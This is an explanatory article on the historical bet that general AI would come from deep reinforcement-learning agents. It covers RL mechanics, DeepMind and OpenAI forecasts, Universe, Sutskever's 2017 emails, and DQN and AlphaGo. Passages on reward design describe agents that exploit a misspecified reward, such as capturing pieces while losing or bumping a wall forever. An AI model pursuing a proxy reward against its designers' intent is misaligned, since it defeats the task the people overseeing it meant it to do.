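# The expectation that general AI would arrive as deep reinforcement-learning agents

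## Background: agents, rewards and two ways of training a network

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that measures how well it is doing, and over many attempts learns to favor actions that bring higher rewards. Between about 2013 and 2020, DeepMind and OpenAI, the two best-known laboratories trying to build general AI, expected much of the progress toward it to come from using this method to train deep neural networks in games and simulators. The most general systems of 2026 instead developed from networks trained to predict text, with reinforcement learning used as a later stage of their training.

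### General AI and the two laboratories

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Nobody has fixed the threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and puts much of the apparent disagreement about its arrival date down to definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries for a number: it takes a well-educated adult as the standard, splits cognition into ten domains, and scores language models on tests adapted from human psychometrics. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory an especially weak spot. (OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.)

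According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that someone else had already used it. In 2010, Legg co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company, now called Google DeepMind, says it began with an interdisciplinary approach to building general AI systems and used games as the testing ground. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had already given a definition of intelligence that suited this programme, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

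OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit in San Francisco, with $1 billion in pledges and Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that AI might in the extreme case reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", but declined to guess when. It praised deep learning in general and did not mention reinforcement learning, though much of the laboratory's early research was on reinforcement learning.

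| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | DeepMind publishes an agent that learns Atari video games from the pixels on the screen |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2015 | DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beats the European champion; OpenAI starts |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one; OpenAI releases Gym, a collection of training environments |
| 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learns Go without human game records; researchers at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, invent the transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models |
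| 2019 | DeepMind's AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents the language model GPT-3 |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain |
| 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a language model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning |
| 2026 | David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, ends his time at DeepMind and heads a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence |

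### The loop

A reinforcement-learning problem consists of an agent, which is the system that chooses actions, and an environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a simulated robot, or a computer desktop. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It may be a fixed table of moves, or it may give probabilities, such as 30% for "left" and 70% for "right".

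The Gym toolkit let researchers write this cycle in a few lines of code. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that resets the environment to get a first observation, then sends it one action at a time. After each action, the program receives a new observation, a reward and a flag showing whether the episode (one complete run, such as a single game) has ended. Gym supplied only the environments, which included Atari games, small Go boards and simulated robots, and researchers supplied the agent.

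In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment. So does the calculation of its reward, even if that happens on a chip inside the robot, because an agent that could set its reward directly would have no task left.

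The reward alone specifies what the agent should achieve. In one of the textbook's examples, a robot that collects empty soda cans gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. For a maze, a reward of −1 per time step works, since the total is highest when the agent gets out fastest. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding intermediate steps that merely look useful. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

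### Return and value in a corridor of four cells

Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The usual choice is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the more distant rewards count. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets discounting as assuming that the interaction will end at each step with probability 1 − γ. That makes 1/(1 − γ) a rough planning horizon, 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 20 for γ = 0.95. Legg and Hutter point out that any such horizon is too short for some task. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

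A value function estimates the return to expect from a given situation, and it depends on the policy that the agent will follow from there. Take a corridor of four cells in a row, A, B, C and D. The agent starts in A and can step left or right. (Stepping left in A means bumping into the wall and staying put.) Entering D pays a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step pays nothing, and γ is 0.9. For an agent that always walks right, the values are easy to work out:

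- From C the reward comes on the next step, so the value is 1.
- From B it comes one step later, which makes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- From A it comes later still: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

An agent that tosses a coin at every step has lower values in the same cells, about 0.74, 0.52 and 0.43 for C, B and A, because it takes longer on average to reach the end.

In both cases the value of a cell equals the reward on the next step plus γ times the value of the cell where that step leads, averaged over whatever might happen. This relation is the Bellman equation, and it allows an agent to learn values without anyone working them out in advance. After each step the agent nudges its old estimate V(s) toward what it has just seen:

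V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The new cell is s′, the reward is r, and η (eta) sets the size of the nudge. The name for this is temporal-difference learning. Start with every estimate at zero, set η to 1 for simplicity, and let the agent walk from A to D three times:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first walk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first walk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second walk | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
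| After the third walk | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first walk, only the last step changes a value. On the second, the step from B leads to a cell that already has a value, and B takes on a share of it. Value spreads backwards from the reward by one cell per walk. With η at 0.5, the values build up more slowly (after three walks A is at about 0.10, B at 0.45 and C at 0.88), but where rewards are partly random, a small η is worth the delay because it averages out the luck.

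An agent can use the values of cells to choose a direction only if it also knows where each action leads. Q-learning removes the need for this knowledge by storing a value for each pair of situation and action. In cell B, stepping right is worth 0.9. Stepping left is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, if the agent walks right from then on. The agent's policy is to pick the action with the larger value.

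### Exploring and exploiting

All this assumed that the agent had already found the reward. Suppose bumping into the wall in A gives a reward of 0.05, and the agent's first move happens to be left. Its estimate for "left" is now above zero, while the one for "right" is still zero. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will bump into the wall forever. That gives a return of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, whereas walking to D would have given 0.81.

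So the agent must sometimes try actions that look worse. Using what it has learned so far is called exploiting, trying something else is called exploring, and time spent on one can't be spent on the other. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle and sticks to it. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Which agent did better depends on how many cycles they run for and how heavily later rewards are discounted.

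The simplest remedy is the epsilon-greedy rule: act at random with a small probability ε, say 10%, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. The rule doesn't consider how far apart the estimates are. With two actions and ε at 10%, the agent picks the higher-rated one 95% of the time, whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Boltzmann exploration, which *Reinforcement Learning* also describes, turns the estimates into probabilities. With the usual settings, the agent then picks the higher-rated action almost always in the first case and only 55% of the time in the second.

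Both rules still depend on the agent first reaching the reward by chance. In the corridor, that takes three steps to the right. Another environment might require thirty correct choices in a row between two actions, and send the agent back to the start after any mistake. Random play would succeed there about once in a billion attempts. Until the first success, every estimate stays at zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

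Exploration also can't fix a badly chosen reward. If the designer raises the reward for bumping into the wall from 0.05 to 0.1, bumping into it forever returns 1.0, more than the 0.81 for reaching D. Staying at the wall is then the correct behavior under these rewards, so the designer has changed the task, even if they meant the wall reward only as a little encouragement.

### What a deep network adds

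An agent in the corridor needs a table with only three entries. But a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has about 10³⁰ possible forms, and an agent will never see most of them even once, let alone often enough to average its returns. So a neural network replaces the table. It takes the picture as input and uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute a value or a probability for each action. When the network has many layers, the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

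Each update now changes weights that are used for every screen, so experience with one screen carries over to similar ones. This lets an agent act sensibly on a screen it has never seen, but an update that improves the estimate for one situation can worsen it for another. In temporal-difference learning, the target r + γV(s′) also comes from the network being updated, so the target changes with every update. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that Q-learning may diverge under these conditions, with estimates that never settle.

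Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's weights directly, in the direction they estimate will raise the expected return. For many common kinds of policy, they provably reach a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. But the estimates are noisy and learning can be slow. Actor-critic methods add a learned value function (the critic) to make updates to the policy (the actor) less noisy. In model-based methods, the agent learns how the environment responds, so it can plan ahead instead of trying everything for real.

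The reason to use a model is sample efficiency, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Value-based and policy-gradient methods often need a lot of experience, which is much easier to collect in a simulator than on a physical robot. For a related reason, Brockman and colleagues wanted Gym's users to report learning time as well as final performance. Users with enough computing power can raise their final scores, and comparing those scores then measures hardware rather than algorithms.

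### Learning from reward and learning from text

Most machine learning does not involve agents or rewards. In supervised learning, people label each example with the correct answer, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and training moves the network's output toward that answer. Self-supervised learning gets the answers from the data itself, by hiding part of the data and training the network to predict it from the rest.

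For a language model the hidden part is the next word, or more exactly the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates it with the sentence about the quick brown fox. After "The quick brown fox", the right continuation is "jumps". If the network gives "jumps" a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At one in a hundred it adds 4.6. A network that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000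 tokens pays 10.4. Training then moves on to "The quick brown fox jumps", where the answer is "over", and so on through the text. GPT-3, the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), learned in this way with 175 billion parameters.

The language model gets much more feedback than the corridor agent. It gets the right answer at every position, while an agent that steps left gets only a zero, which doesn't indicate that stepping right would have been better. The reward can be even sparser when researchers apply reinforcement learning to text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies the case of one reward, 0 or 1, for a whole sequence. In that case, a text of a thousand tokens supplies a thousand corrections under next-word training but only one reward under reinforcement learning.

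The two methods also differ in where their data come from. The text exists before training starts, and a bad prediction does not change the sentence that follows. An agent's experience depends on its own policy, so an agent that never leaves cell A will never collect data about cell D. Exploration is therefore a problem for reinforcement learning but not for pure prediction.

Prediction, however, depends on what people have already written, and it trains a network to match that text, mistakes included. A reward can score an answer or a move that no human ever produced, provided that someone can define success and the agent sometimes achieves it.

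One network can learn both ways, and the calculations for the two can be very similar. In the Self-Taught Reasoner, which *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* examines, a language model writes its own answers, the training program discards those with a reward of 0, and the model then trains on the rest with the ordinary next-word loss.

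## What DeepMind and OpenAI said they expected

DeepMind put reinforcement learning first, and David Silver, who led its work on the method, explained why most clearly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published on the company's website in June 2016, Silver (2016) said DeepMind's goal was to create artificial agents with performance and generality similar to humans'. The agents would learn by trial and error from rewards and punishments alone, and would build their knowledge from raw input such as pixels.

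In a tutorial for a conference that summer, also called *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Silver put this as the formula "AI = RL + DL". Reinforcement learning (RL) would define the objective, deep learning (DL) would supply the mechanism, and together they would produce general intelligence. DeepMind was looking for "a single agent which can solve any human-level task".

The formula appeared on a slide and may not have been a considered forecast, but Silver kept to the idea. In a 2020 podcast, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *What is Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, he described reinforcement learning as the science of intelligence itself, in the form of an agent that interacts with an environment. A course at National Taiwan University had also taught the formula, in almost the same words, in December 2016.

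DeepMind's actual agents were much narrower. For its best-known Atari results, it had trained a separate network for each of 50 games. Silver reported that by 2016 one network could learn several of them, but learning several games is different from using experience from old games to master a new one.

### Games as a measure of intelligence

The idea of testing general intelligence with games is older than these results. Legg and Hutter had turned their definition of intelligence into a formula:

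Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent π can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. Nobody can compute the sum, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

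In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) proposed a more practical test that would use only games, limit computing time, and average the agent's score over a random sample of games. They kept the assumption that an intelligent agent is one that maximizes a numerical reward. They granted that some intelligence might be purely contemplative, but could not see how anyone would measure it. They also warned against hoping to learn about intelligence from a single game, because researchers had once argued that serious progress in chess would produce techniques for real-world problems, and it had not done so.

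### OpenAI's goals of June 2016

Six months after its founding, OpenAI (2016) published a set of technical goals under the names of Ilya Sutskever, its research director, Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and the co-chairs Altman and Musk. There were four:

- a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments, made up of Gym tasks;
- a robot that does basic housework, using hardware bought off the shelf;
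- an agent that carries out complex tasks described in language, and asks when the description is ambiguous;
- a single agent able to solve any game in the metric.

The metric is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but it specifies the user's goal rather than any goal. The other three goals, including the one about language, describe agents. OpenAI noted that promising algorithms existed for translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to need new "learning algorithms and paradigms" for those tasks. More generally, it warned that "our current ideas will not be enough to achieve our long-term goal".

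Of the four goals, OpenAI has most clearly reached the one about language, using models first trained to predict text. It never produced the household robot.

### From Gym to Universe

OpenAI had released Gym in April 2016. Brockman and colleagues gave all its environments the same interface, so a researcher could move a learning algorithm from an Atari game to a simulated robot or a multi-digit addition task with little extra work.

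Moving a trained agent to a different kind of task was harder. An Atari agent chooses among joystick positions, while a robot needs forces for its joints, and a network built for one has the wrong inputs and outputs for the other. Agents also started each Gym task from scratch. Brockman and colleagues postponed sequences of tasks in which an agent could build on what it had learned before. Gym had no hidden test set either, so a high score might only mean that somebody had tuned the algorithm to that task.

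In December 2016, OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform that let an agent use a computer much as a person does. For every task, the agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements through remote-desktop software. In principle, any program that a person could operate could become a training environment, even without access to its code.

The agent received its reward over a separate connection. For Atari games, software could read the score from the game's memory, but the thousands of small Flash games on the web all stored it differently. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read the score off the screen. The release contained 1,000 Flash games, 100 of them with rewards, as well as the Atari games and 80 small browser tasks. The easiest browser tasks required the agent to click a particular button, and the harder ones to reply to a message in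 a simulated email program.

OpenAI wanted a single agent that would use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, and said this would be "a major step towards general intelligence". It pointed out that AlphaGo could beat anyone at Go but couldn't play another board game after having the rules explained to it. In *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Brockman said the tasks should become so diverse that an agent could do well across them only by learning something general.

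Other laboratories were building environments too. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, published that week, OpenAI's Jack Clark listed DeepMind's 3D world and its StarCraft II project with the games company Blizzard, Facebook's own StarCraft platform, and Microsoft's version of Minecraft for AI research. He concluded that the strategic contest in AI was now about environments and computation rather than static datasets. He was right about computation, but static datasets later became important again in the form of text.

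### Why little came of Universe

In the first results, an agent trained for an hour scored +17 at Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, with the game running at four times its normal speed. People playing the same version scored −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games, but it failed on some of the browser tasks because the agent rarely found a reward. OpenAI could solve these by training the network to copy recordings of people doing them.

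By April 2018, OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* (2016) carried a notice directing users to a successor, Gym Retro. When OpenAI introduced Gym Retro, it wrote that it had been unable to get good results from Universe because Universe ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because reading a game's state from the screen was often unreliable.

Unlike an ordinary Gym environment, which waits for the agent's next action, a Universe game kept running while the agent computed and while its key presses crossed the network. Over the public internet, about 150 milliseconds passed between an image and the response to it, or nine frames at 60 frames per second, so the screen had changed by the time the action took effect. When the software misread a score, the agent learned from a wrong reward.

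Running in real time was a problem because agents needed so much practice. In its launch post, OpenAI mentioned tens of millions of trials in a standard training run. If a game takes a minute and 32 copies run at once, as in one of OpenAI's experiments, ten million games take 217 days. A simulator running at a hundred times normal speed would need just over two days.

Two people who worked at OpenAI at the time also blame the learning itself. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman called Universe "a deeply correct idea but way too early", perhaps by a decade, according to *John Schulman*, TeamDay's summary of a 2025 interview. The team had tried to train one agent on many environments together, but the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalize. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the browser tasks, told Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that an agent pressing keys at random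 gets rewards too rarely to learn anything, however much computing power it uses. He said the agent first needs a network that already represents the world well, which today's computer-using agents get from a language model.

Both are speaking with hindsight, but the history of the successor, OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, supports them. It ran about 1,000 console games in emulators and read scores directly from memory, which solved many of the technical problems. It did not produce a general agent either, and OpenAI archived the project in May 2026. The browser tasks had already supported the same view at launch, because a network that first imitated people could do tasks that trial and error alone could not.

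Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement-learning researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, had doubted from the start that Universe would lead to general AI, though for another reason. Learning by trial and error involves many mistakes, and outside a simulator those mistakes may affect people. She told MIT Technology Review that she didn't want a million students to miss out on fractions while an agent learned to teach.

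The original idea, that an AI trained end to end on pixels, keyboard and mouse could help with any task, survived. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman traced it back to November 2015 and said that computer use had now "really crossed the threshold".

### The emails of 2017

OpenAI's private forecasts were bolder than its public ones. OpenAI (2024) published some early emails during its legal dispute with Musk, who had left in 2018. One of them, an update Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman on June 12, 2017, has a section headed "Self play as a key path to AGI".

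Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Sutskever argued that such an agent always faces a challenge of the right difficulty, since its opponents are about as good as it is. It has to improve to win, but its opponents improve too, so it has to keep improving. Even a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, which is how self-play gets "something out of nothing". Sutskever concluded that the agents would have to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". The argument assumes that winning takes general intelligence, not just skill at one particular game.

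Sutskever was much less confident about results in the same update. He wrote that the agents that were supposed to develop a language were doing "stuff" (the quotation marks are his), and that the team had made less progress than it wanted on the rapid learning of new games.

A month later, on July 12, Sutskever set out a timetable for AGI. He wrote that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only lacked fast enough computers. He said breakthroughs came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments, so faster hardware would make new discoveries possible.

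He did not think the existing algorithms were enough. Nobody yet knew how to make a system curious, have it look for underlying causes like a scientist, or get it to apply what it had learned in unfamiliar situations. But he expected researchers with enough hardware to work this out. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment would use so much computation that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments "in a competitive multiagent simulation", a simulated world in which many agents compete, which puts the discovery between 2023 and 2025. The hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

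This was also a request for money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs (the chips used for training) to 5,000 as soon as possible, and Musk was a major donor, so Sutskever had a reason to sound optimistic. Still, he gave dates and quantities, and most of them are now easy to check. The table also includes a July 20 update from the fuller collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

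| Forecast in 2017 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An agent masters the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | It beat the world's best players on August 11, 2017 |
| OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a network | August 2017 | Nobody has |
| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | OpenAI's hand did it in October 2019, but often failed |
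| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Still not true in 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Neural networks reached this point in the mid-2020s |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaCode was about average among human entrants in 2022 |
| Convincing chatbots exist, but none passes the Turing test | July 2020 | GPT-3 came out in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 |
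| Deep-learning hardware gets ten times faster every year | 2021–2022 | Far slower |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI through competition in simulation | 2023–2025 | The most general systems came from predicting text |

Sutskever's forecast for Dota was off by only a month, and his forecast for chatbots by a couple of years at most. He was furthest off on robotics and chip speed. A tenfold gain every year for four or five years would have made chips 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Nvidia's leading data-center chip became about eight times faster at the arithmetic used in training between 2017 and 2022, going from about 125 trillion operations per second to just under 1,000 trillion. Laboratories got most of their extra computing power by buying more chips and running them for longer.

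The $10 billion is harder to judge. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had trained its 2026 model Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, twenty times as many as Sutskever had asked for. At an assumed price of $35,000 each, 100,000 GPUs cost $3.5 billion, so the hardware for a single training run could still fit the budget, but a laboratory's whole supply would not. People also disagree about whether anyone has built AGI. Brockman said OpenAI had once imagined a moment everyone would recognize, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

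Sutskever's dates for AGI look more accurate than his prediction of how it would be developed. Language models became useful across many subjects in the years he had named, but they did not gain that ability by competing in a simulated world.

### Other bets

OpenAI never relied on reinforcement learning alone. In November 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement, *Introducing YC AI*. At that point the laboratory was still going to be part of YC Research, a non-profit linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator. The draft names "unsupervised and reinforcement learning" as the places to look for the next breakthroughs. Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabeled data, and predicting the next word is one form of it.

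Sutskever expressed a similar view in February 2016. Musk had written that he was surprised how long the field was taking to "figure out concepts", which didn't sound very hard to him. Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not be enough, because the field would still have to solve unsupervised learning, transfer learning (using knowledge from one task in another) and learning over a lifetime. He added, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now".

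In that email, he also wrote that large computing clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas from top people. By June 2017, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. So he had changed his mind about scale while OpenAI was still training agents in games, and his new view applied equally to other kinds of network.

Both laboratories funded such work. On Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Brockman used a text model rather than a game as his example of what larger models might bring. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. DeepMind had assembled a large set of questions and answers from news articles, and Clark's newsletter also reported DeepMind's research on how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

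Not everyone at OpenAI believed in games as a route to AGI. Karpathy told Patel he had always been "a bit suspicious" of them and had wanted something more like an accountant, able to do office work on a computer. He now calls the period of reinforcement learning on games a misstep that OpenAI shared with much of the field. His work on the browser tasks suggests that he had these doubts at the time.

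By March 2019, OpenAI's leaders had become more cautious in public than Sutskever had been in private. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever based their case for taking AGI seriously on the progress of deep learning as a whole since 2012, and wrote that it was hard to know how far away AGI was.

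## How agents learned Atari, Go and chess

Much of this optimism came from a series of game-playing programs that DeepMind published between 2013 and 2019. The first learned seven Atari games from the screen. The last, MuZero, learned Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari games, and planned its moves without being given the rules.

### Atari from the screen

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. The network received the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions, but no description of what a ball or an enemy looked like.

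The software shrank each frame to 84 by 84 gray pixels and stacked the last four frames, since a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The network turned this stack into one number for each joystick action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each number estimated the discounted return from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent chose an action with the epsilon-greedy rule.

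After each step, the training program computed a target for the action just taken:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next screen, and the last term is the network's estimate for the best action there. Training changed the weights to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Suppose the estimate for "left" is 2.0, moving left earns 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 3.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the estimate for "left" should go up. This is the same as the corridor update, except that it uses the best next action even if the agent does something else. The agent can therefore learn about good play while still exploring.

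Researchers considered this update unstable when combined with a neural network. Successive frames are almost identical, so the network would train on thousands of near-copies of one situation. Its training data also shift whenever its policy changes.

The remedy was a replay memory, which stored the last million steps. Each update used 32 steps drawn at random, so the network trained on a mix of old and new situations and could learn from the same step several times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that the network performed far worse without it. In the game Breakout, the average score dropped from about 317 to 10.

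Those figures come from a larger version of DQN, published in *Nature* in February 2015. It added a second copy of the network, called the target network, to compute the targets. The copy takes on the main network's current weights only once every 10,000 updates, which keeps the targets fixed in between.

The 2013 results already showed where the method worked. The human scores below come from an expert who had played each game for about two hours.

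| Game | Random play | DQN (average) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN did well at the games that mostly reward quick reactions. Mnih and colleagues attributed its poor scores at Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies. They used the same network design and settings for all seven games, except that the agent saw every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval.

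The 2015 version covered 49 games. DQN scored more than 75% on 29 of them, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. It scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders and get past a skull to reach a key before the game's score changes. Random joystick movements almost never get that far.

Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, worked around this problem by starting the agent at points that human players had already reached. The agent's scores improved substantially, but people had done part of the exploring for it.

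### AlphaGo's four parts

A game of Go ends with a clear result, but there are far too many possible games to search. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The same calculation for chess gives about 10¹²³. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reduced the search with two neural networks. A policy network selected the few moves worth considering, and a value network evaluated positions without playing them to the end.

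The policy network was first trained to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on an online server. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. This stage took three weeks on 50 GPUs.

Then the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself for a day. After a win, the training program made every move the network had played somewhat more likely, and after a loss it made them less likely. Good moves in a lost game also became less likely, but over more than a million games these errors tend to average out. The improved network beat the original in over 80% of games.

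The value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Silver and his co-authors first trained it on complete human games, and it memorized them, because the positions in a game look alike and share one result. So they had the improved policy network play 30 million new games and trained the value network on one position from each. Its error on positions it had not seen fell from 0.37 to 0.23.

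During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time and keeps statistics on each move. Every simulated continuation starts at the current position and follows the moves with the highest

Q + u, where u ∝ P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result so far after that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of earlier visits. A move with P = 0.6 and 11 visits averaging 0.50 gets a bonus of 0.6/12 = 0.05, for a total of 0.55. Another move with P = 0.2 and one visit, with a result of 0.48, gets a bonus of 0.2/2 = 0.10, for a total of 0.58, so the search tries it next. This example leaves out a factor that grows with the total number of visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network scores it, a fast and crude policy plays the game out to the end, and AlphaGo averages the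 two results. After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal ones. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol five months later.

AlphaGo's success was only partly due to reinforcement learning. Its search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the one improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Self-play contributed mainly through the value network. AlphaGo also received hand-made inputs, including one showing whether a common capturing sequence called a ladder would work.

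### Search as the teacher

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in October 2017, dropped the human games, the hand-made inputs and the fast playouts. It also merged the two networks into one that outputs move probabilities p and a value v.

A network that starts with random weights has nobody to imitate, so the search supplies the example. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The share of visits that each move gets forms a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because the search has looked at what happens several moves later. The program plays a move according to π, continues to the end of the game, and records the winner as z, which is +1 or −1. Training then reduces

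l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value toward the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search uses 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The network then trains toward 60%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can use its simulations to look further ahead and produce a better π. Every game ends with a score under the real rules, so losses keep correcting a network that overrates a position. Without this correction, the loop could reinforce its own mistakes.

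After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) while the older version used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days then won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first learned from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

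The most informative experiment compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human moves and the other by self-play. The network trained on human moves was better at predicting them, and it also played better at first. Within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it, so imitation had limited how well a program could play Go.

Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. It rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored new variations, but it learned ladders, which human beginners learn early, only late in training.

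Search remained essential after training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. Without search, its network played the move to which it assigned the highest probability and was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

### From one board game to many

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. AlphaZero allowed for draws and dropped a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. It used the same settings in every game, except that the random exploration was scaled to the usual number of legal moves.

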